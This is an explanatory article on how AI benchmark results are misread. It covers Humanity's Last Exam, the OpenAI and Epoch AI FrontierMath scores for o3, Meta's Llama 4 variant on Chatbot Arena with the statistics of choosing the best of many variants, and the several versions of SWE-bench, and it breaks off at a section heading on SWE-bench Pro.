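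HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The refinement matters because experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the original answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score about 85% on the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one attempt per question and no tools, so the conditions behind the 68% are closer to o1's than those behind the 74.2%. The gap between the two recent scores also doesn't show which Claude model is better. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, eight points below Opus 5.5.

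The exam's first scores were low partly by design. Its makers had tried the candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models failed, much as AI2 had chosen the Challenge Set of its science exam. A new model no more capable than o1, but with different weaknesses, would have scored somewhat higher.

Even so, the growth is real and very large. Tools played no part in the 68%, and the choice of questions cannot account for the growth. If the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond all come from the 2,500 in the current edition, the roughly 680 that Opus 5.5 answered correctly would make up 27% of that edition, even if it failed all the other 1,500. That assumption is far too pessimistic, and it still gives more than three times o1's score. These numbers don't establish that models have become nine times better at expert questions, but it is a much bigger mistake to keep quoting the 8% as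 a sign of what AI cannot do.

### The case for reporting a maximum

Requiring companies to report one attempt with a standard prompt can also be unfair. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, an earlier Google model that often did worse when asked to reason in steps, although most models do better. A test that required written reasoning would have understated PaLM's ability, while forbidding it would have understated the ability of PaLM's rivals. Letting each model use the method that suits it best avoids both errors.

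The maximum score is also the right one to use for some decisions. Judging whether a model could help with a dangerous task requires knowing what a determined user can get out of it, and such a user can easily ask 32 times. That user can also apply consensus scoring, because it requires no answer key. Counting a task as solved if any one of many tries is right is less realistic, because those tries help only users who can recognise the right answer.

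This argument justifies comparing one model's highest score with another's, but not the charts from Google and xAI, which compared a model's highest score with a rival's ordinary one. Google had even tested GPT-4 with the procedure it used for Gemini Ultra, but still put GPT-4's lower score on its web page.

A model's maximum score should also be reported with its cost. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines nine tests, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its low effort setting, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. For a company that runs a model a million times a day, the score at the cheaper setting may be more relevant.

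Most users also ask once and need the answer to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four similar tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right with one try at each. They solved at least one task in every group, but all four in only 85.8% of groups on average.

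## A company's score and an independent score: o3 on FrontierMath

A company may report the most its model can do, while an outsider measures what the public version does in an ordinary run. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which no earlier model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the newly released o3 and got about 10%. The two scores came from different models, run with different amounts of computing power on different sets of problems, and probably with different harnesses. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, nevertheless wrote that the model had "performed worse than OpenAI originally stated".

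*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, a set of hundreds of new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another exact object, such as a matrix, that a program can check. Someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. In one public sample problem, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days.

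### Easy and hard problems in one score

FrontierMath's problems vary widely in difficulty. Scientific American describes the first three tiers as undergraduate, graduate and research level. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses "research-level" only for a fourth tier, added in 2025, and describes the hardest problems in the first three as suitable for an advanced graduate student. The systems-analysis.ru reference article *FrontierMath* says the design targets were 20% of problems in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3, while other accounts from the time put a quarter of the problems in Tier 1.

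The launch announcement said that the Fields Medalist Terence Tao had reviewed some of the research-level problems, and quoted him calling them "extremely challenging". When OpenAI announced o3's score, a post on X used Tao's remark without mentioning that he had seen only some of the problems. Other users attached a note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), explaining that Tao had meant only the hardest questions. The Second Thoughts blog post *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* also used the quotation to introduce the whole benchmark, but added that roughly a quarter of the problems were reportedly about as hard as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Without that information, a reader could think o3 had solved a quarter of the problems that impressed Tao.

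Some commentators made the opposite mistake and suspected that o3 had solved only problems in the easiest tier, Tier 1, because its score was about equal to that tier's share of the benchmark. Second Thoughts quotes a breakdown by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that makes this unlikely. Of the problems that models had solved so far, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. If the same split held for o3, about 60% of its correct answers were to problems above Tier 1. Glazer also thought that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, relied on shortcuts instead of mathematical understanding. A correct answer to a Tier 3 problem is therefore weaker evidence of research ability than the label suggests.

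There is little human data to compare these scores with. According to systems-analysis.ru, eight teams of strong students and experts at MIT spent four and a half hours on 23 problems, with internet access. The average team solved about 19%, and the teams together solved about 35%. With so few problems and so little time, the test cannot show whether a model that scores 25% is better than a team of mathematicians.

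### Why OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores differed

OpenAI's December chart showed 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the livestream that o3 had reached the 25.2% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power on each problem. The chart also showed a lower score for o3 with less computing power. Glazer later pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that this score was 10% or less.

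A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI got 11%. OpenAI called its numbers provisional, and its chart showed only the results without tools.

| Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
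| Previewed o3 | OpenAI | High compute | 25.2% |
| Previewed o3 | OpenAI | Lower compute | 10% or less |
| Released o3 | Epoch AI | Python tool | about 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | Python tool | over 32% |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | No tools | 10% or less |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | Python tool | 11% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gaps: more computing power, a stronger harness and a different set of problems. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not say how much each mattered. For o3, a fourth possible reason is that the model changed.

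The evidence is strongest for computing power. OpenAI's two December scores for o3 were at least 15 points apart, and the lower one was no higher than Epoch AI's. Glazer, who had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, described it as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and starting again. Epoch AI let models generate less text. In November 2025, it raised its limit tenfold to a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem because models increasingly exceeded the old one. The released o3 would therefore have had a limit of about 100,000.

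A stronger harness probably helped too, but no published result separates its effect from that of computing power. The Python tool alone cannot explain the gap for o3-mini, because o3-mini had the tool in both tests. OpenAI may also have let the models answer many times and chosen among the answers. Second Thoughts understood o3's high setting to mean 1,000 attempts per problem, but Glazer said Epoch AI did not know what the higher scores involved.

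As with the ARC-AGI results, the released o3 was also a different model from the preview. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said that the company had made the released model more cost-efficient and more generally useful. It is unclear how much the change affected o3's performance in mathematics, because Epoch AI's score is for the released model only. The change may not have mattered much, since the gap between the company's score and the independent one is even larger for o3-mini, even though OpenAI published that model's score on the day of its release.

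The set of problems had changed as well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used the November 2024 version, with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in the February 2025 version. If the added problems were much harder, the score would fall even if nothing else changed. But there is a limit to how far it could fall. A quarter of 180 is 45, and if o3 had solved those 45 again and none of the new problems, its score would have been

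$$\frac{45}{290} \approx 15.5\%$$

Epoch AI's 10% is 29 of 290 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the 290 include all 180 problems in the other set, the difference between the sets therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the scores.

That assumption is nearly right. The February version had 300 problems, and Besiroglu and colleagues' conflict-of-interest statement indicates that these included all the earlier ones. Ten of the 300 are public and do not count towards Epoch AI's score, so at least 170 of the 180 should be among the 290. If o3 had solved all ten public problems and failed all 120 new ones, it would have solved 35 of the 290, or 12.1%. That is within Epoch AI's margin of error, but o3 is very unlikely to have failed every new problem. The gap from Epoch AI's score is larger for o3-mini. A score of 32% on 180 problems is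 about 58 correct answers, or 20% of 290, and Epoch AI got 11%.

OpenAI's 25% is best read as the most the company could get out of its preview, and Epoch AI's 10% as what the released model scored in a standard run. Glazer was fairly sure that users could not reach the higher level with the public o3-mini. The LessWrong post shows the confusion this caused. Glazer had expected a model with 25% on FrontierMath to "crush the IMO", yet the post's author found that the public o3-mini did worse on high-school competition problems than the author had in ninth grade. The author thought the main reason for the mismatch was that those problems require proofs, while FrontierMath checks only the final answer. Glazer commented that OpenAI's high-scoring run had also allowed far more reasoning time than users could get.

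Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on the same 290 problems in Epoch AI's own test, although with the larger token limit. Anyone who had dismissed the 25% as hype would therefore soon have underestimated AI. The 38% may be slightly low, because Epoch AI counted ten problems as wrong after repeated connection errors.

### What OpenAI's access to the problems does and doesn't explain

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the support earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

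According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch AI conceded that it had not been clear enough about the relationship and should have informed the contributors more systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said it should have pushed harder to be open from the start.

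OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems, and its staff denied training on them. Even without training on the problems, a company can benefit from access to them, for example by trying several harnesses and keeping the one that solves the most.

Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the gap between the two o3 scores. OpenAI had the solutions to most of Epoch AI's 290 problems, so if o3 had memorised them, it should have done well in Epoch AI's test too. This is weaker evidence about whether the preview memorised answers, since it was a different model.

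The secrecy was a good reason to want an independent check of OpenAI's score, but Epoch AI was free to run one and to publish a result that embarrassed its funder, as it did in April. The economist Paul Romer therefore overstated the problem when he wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out problems when the funding became known, so it could not yet use them to check OpenAI's score. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out set. That set is only partly hidden, since OpenAI receives the problem statements. It is also easy to confuse with the 290 "private" problems, which are merely unpublished. One FrontierMath contributor who commented on the LessWrong post had confused the two, and could find no public results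 for the held-out set.

Tier 4 provides better evidence. OpenAI has 28 of its 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI has kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 held-out problems. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI did not have and 11% of those it did, the reverse of what one would expect if leaked answers had helped. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and a result for GPT-5 Pro cannot confirm the o3 preview's score.

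### Errors in 42% of the problems

Faulty problems turned out to affect FrontierMath scores more widely. At the launch, Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third. On 12 June it released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these figures:

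| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The errors affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, about eight times the early estimate of roughly 1 in 20. Part of the difference may come from what counted as an error. According to systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, which is close to the early estimate, but also six cases of missing assumptions. The sample was also so small that two wrong answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

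Two earlier corrections to Tier 4, from January 2026, show how such errors affect scores. The grader for one problem had an error, and Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had in fact answered it correctly. In another problem, the statement itself was wrong, so Epoch AI had to rerun the stronger models on the corrected text.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the June correction, while their ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong for every model. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the errors also limited how high a score could go. If none of the affected problems had been solvable as written and graded, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original benchmark. The true limit was probably higher, because some models guessed the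 intended version of a faulty problem. Both o3 scores come from the uncorrected problems, so the errors do not explain the gap between them, but both scores may well have been too low.

Scores from before and after the correction also can't be compared directly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the old version, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one. The 49-point difference reflects both a better model and corrected problems, and separating the two effects requires running the same model on both versions.

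Many readers see such trends on Our World in Data, a website that charts public statistics. As of August 2026, the data behind its chart *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) did not mark the change of version. The data included only scores from the old version, because the site had last collected them on 11 June, a day before the correction. The description still referred to 350 problems and did not mention that Epoch AI had since found errors in 42% of them. If the site adds the new scores to the same line without a break, the chart will show a jump that is partly due to corrections in the answer key.

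The series also lists "Claude Opus 4" with the dates May, August and November 2025, which are the release dates of Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5. A reader could mistake progress between models for changes within a single model.

### How close the top scores are

When the corrected version came out, Claude Fable 5 led both parts in Epoch AI's tests, with 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4, which is meant to be much harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since set the record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, which combines several benchmarks.

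Small differences at this level mean little, especially on Tier 4. Two of its 43 problems are public, so the score is based on the other 41, and each is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5 answered 36 of them correctly, for a score of 88% with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. On the 285 private problems of Tiers 1-3, the interval for the 87% score is about 4 points either way.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes what is probably a Tier 4 example. In OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the score of its rival Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. If the test was Tier 4, the drop of nearly ten points came from only four problems.

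### Four benchmarks called FrontierMath

The name "FrontierMath" now covers four benchmarks: Tiers 1-3, Tier 4, and two sets of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI selected them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the first set, Open Problems, as questions that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can check. As of July 2026, the set had 15 problems, and AI had solved one.

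The other is FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026. Its 68 conjectures come from the work of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. One of those four, Claude Fable 5, has scores of 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 0% on FrontierMath Erdős. Someone who saw the two scores without the benchmarks' full names might think the model had become much worse at mathematics, as with o3's scores on the two editions of ARC-AGI.

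The 3% also understates what AI can do with such problems. A model may find a proof but exhaust its budget before translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts at the 68 conjectures, with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, the model solved five. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI published these results separately and stressed that Astra's score was still 3%.

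In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 proofs produced with its own resources, which solved many of the 68 conjectures at once. No model had done this within Epoch AI's limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the conjectures as solved by the end of that month, including solutions by both people and AI. Because the proofs may enter the training data of new models, Epoch AI suggests leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

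## A tested model that was not the released model: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and published a Chatbot Arena score on the same day, but the score belonged to a different version of the model. OpenAI, by comparison, released o3 four months after its preview. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI answers, the version Meta entered ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

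### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as an academic project. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Unlike the benchmarks discussed so far, it has no answer key. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway the result.

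A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of ratings that best accounts for all the votes. (The site first used Elo, the similar system from chess, and many people still call its ratings Elo scores.) If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

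$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A has 1400 points and B has 1300, the exponent is −0.25 and the formula gives A a 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, chance of winning. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. It counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes.

Arena ratings are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate, so a rating of 1417 can't be interpreted without the ratings of other models.

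### What Meta announced and what it released

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Maverick as offering the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Fine print in Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

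Meta had disclosed that the tested model differed from the released one, but the disclosure was easy to miss. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison told The Verge that the second place had been really impressive but that the score was now worthless: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

Two days after the release, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and promised to test the downloadable one. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised for human preference, and announced a change to its leaderboard policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* places it behind older rivals such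 as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the published comparisons, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It fell from second to fifth place when the Arena's style control setting, which is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting from the ratings, was turned on. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of its success. The rest may have come from better answers, or from a friendlier tone that style control did not measure.

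Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early technical problems at the services running Llama 4.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account in an interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". This confirms from inside the company that the aim was a better score. But LeCun may have been describing only the special version used for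 the Arena, which Meta had already disclosed. His remarks do not support the rumour about training on test questions.

### Why the best of many variants gets an inflated rating

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many more versions on the Arena. The team combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under code names, and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 to Meta and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The collection period also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4.

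A company that tests many variants can publish the best result and withdraw the others. This raises the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating is partly luck.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. The highest of 27 such ratings will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high, or 22 points. The same calculation for other numbers of variants and votes gives:

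| Equally good variants | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points raises a model's expected win rate against an otherwise equal rival only from 50% to 53%. But Arena ratings are close together, so 22 points can move a model up several places. When Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different code names, the two entries got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

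The Arena replied that the confidence intervals of these two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy ratings will choose the higher one and so always benefits from the noise.

The Arena's better argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the earlier luck doesn't carry over to the new votes. If a model's score is 22 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, another 9,000 will reduce the excess to about 2 points. The Arena puts the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, which slightly overstates the effect of luck because it ignores ties.

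Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. The Arena objected that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times what chance alone would produce with 1,000 votes.

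Real variants do differ in quality, though, and The Decoder reports the objection that treating them as equally good is unrealistic. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The gain from choosing the better version lasts, because visitors prefer that version. The Arena considers this a benefit, since testing helps companies find their best model, but it also gives them an advantage over a rival that enters only one version.

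Neither effect can be measured for Llama 4, because the ratings of Meta's private variants are not public. New votes would not have corrected the misleading second-place ranking either, because they would have gone to the experimental version.

### Which points remain disputed

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. The Arena replied that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results that only the developer would see. But the Arena also promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. So the rules disclosed private testing, but apparently did not spell out that a developer could test many variants at once.

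Whether developers had equal access is harder to settle. The Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena. They replied in the paper that Cohere had tested no private variants before this study. They also found none from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could ask for private testing.

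The two sides also gave different figures for the share of votes that involved open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. In the paper, 8.9% is the share for fully open-source models only, and models with open weights account for another 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

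A larger share of the votes matters because developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. The Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

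These prompts can help a developer prepare for later votes. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January. The team also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would raise a rating on the live site.

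### How the Arena treats unreleased models now

Companies may still test several variants under code names. Each variant stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it, according to the Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The company gets the result privately. If the company then releases the model, the Arena marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

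A company can also launch a model on the Arena up to two weeks before its general release. It must then confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could not have kept its second place unless Meta had also released it.

The policy does not limit the number of variants or require the Arena to publish the ratings of withdrawn ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, suggesting a maximum of three variants at a time. A reader still cannot tell how many variants the first-place model was chosen from.

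LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in 2025, promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the current text promises only "a fraction of the data". The Arena has meanwhile become a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. If the companies the Arena ranks are among its customers, it has a financial reason to accommodate them.

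### A ranking of preferences

An Arena rating measures how often visitors to the site, using their own prompts, prefer a model's answers to those of other models. This is useful, especially to a company choosing a model for a chatbot. The Arena also avoids some weaknesses of fixed tests, because visitors keep asking new questions and a model cannot simply memorise the answers.

But companies and journalists often treat the rating as a measure of general ability. The Verge wrote that second place had seemed to make Maverick a serious challenger to the best closed models. Even Singh and colleagues call the Arena the "go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems".

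The visitors are not a representative sample of AI users, and their prompts do not cover everything people use AI for. Singh and colleagues say the visitors lean towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A visitor may also prefer a confident, well-formatted answer without noticing that it is wrong. In the training experiment, the model that did so much better on ArenaHard gave answers that appealed more to the judge, but it showed no sign of knowing more. It scored slightly lower on the knowledge test MMLU, with 65.9% instead of 66.5%.

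Some abilities hardly affect the Arena rating. Singh and colleagues report that the Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, a few pages of text. The Decoder describes a test of how well models understand long stories, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right at about 120,000 tokens and Maverick got 28.1%. Part of this gap may come from the early technical problems that Al-Dahle mentioned, and the test probably used the released Maverick, not the experimental one. Still, Arena visitors could not have pasted in a text that long, so the two models' neighbouring ranks did not measure this ability.

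The released Maverick's 32nd place can just as easily be misread as a sign that the model was bad. Ranks exaggerate small differences. The nine models between Singh and colleagues' two versions lay within 38 points, and a model with a 38-point lead wins only about 55% of votes. On Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, the released Maverick scored 49, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was popular at the time yet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5 on the Arena.

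## One benchmark family, many versions: SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for AI coding, scores models by running tests on the code they write. Unlike in Chatbot Arena, which relies on visitors' opinions, a friendly tone or good formatting cannot raise the score. The results are still easy to misread, partly because the name covers many sets of tasks and partly because many of the tests are faulty.

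The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A programmer later submits a change that fixes the bug, usually along with new tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. A grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the edit has broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

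In one task, a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashes when a user enters `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test enters the same expression and checks the result. The issue describes exactly what the test requires, which is not true of every task.

### Versions and subsets

The original 2023 benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The SWE-bench website now lists six versions, and in 2025 Scale AI added SWE-Bench Pro, which applies the same method to other projects.

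| Version | Tasks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (original) | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | A cheaper and easier selection from the original |
| Verified | 500 | A selection from the original that software developers screened for faults |
| Bash Only | 500 | The Verified tasks, with every model in the same simple harness |
| Multilingual | 300 | Issues from 42 projects in 9 programming languages |
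| Multimodal | 480 | Issues that include images |
| Pro, public set | 731 | Issues from 11 public projects |
| Pro, commercial set | 276 | Private code from 18 startup projects |
| Pro, held-out set | 858 | Unpublished tasks from 12 other public projects |

The three Pro sets add up to 1,865 tasks, but most published Pro scores cover only the 731 public ones. Scores on the same tasks may also measure different things. According to SWE-bench, the main Verified leaderboard includes systems that try a task several times and review the results, while the Bash Only leaderboard compares the models alone.

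Other groups have added more versions. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a leaderboard for a smaller version of Verified. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 28.2% of the tasks in another version, Senior SWE-bench, in July 2026. The same model got 97.0% on Verified in an independent run listed in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A careless headline writer could present either number as Opus 5's score on SWE-bench.

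The choice of tasks alone can double a score. To make Verified, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. The team discarded every task in which even one reviewer found a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including many sound ones. Verified consists of 500 of the rest. In the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of Verified.

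Verified contains a smaller share of long tasks than the original SWE-bench, but this doesn't fully explain its higher scores. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found no such rise on Lite, whose higher scores come from an easier selection of tasks.

Pro is designed to be harder than Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes small edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. To limit contamination, the team used public projects with licences such as the GPL, which create legal obstacles to commercial reuse, and obtained private code from startups.

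Anthropic reported scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 51.6% on SWE-bench Pro. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the first score, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* quotes the second. Harder tasks or less contamination on Pro could explain the 29-point gap, but these two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

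AI Tech Connect's *What just happened on the coding-agent leaderboard* nevertheless calls the 48-point gap between the scores it gives Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, "the honest measure" of how much of the Verified score the model had learned rather than reasoned out. The Pro score is probably also wrong. It matches Scale AI's result for Claude Opus 4.5, while Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard (November 2026)* lists Mythos Preview at 77.8%, which would reduce the gap to 16 points.

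### Company set-ups and uniform set-ups on Pro

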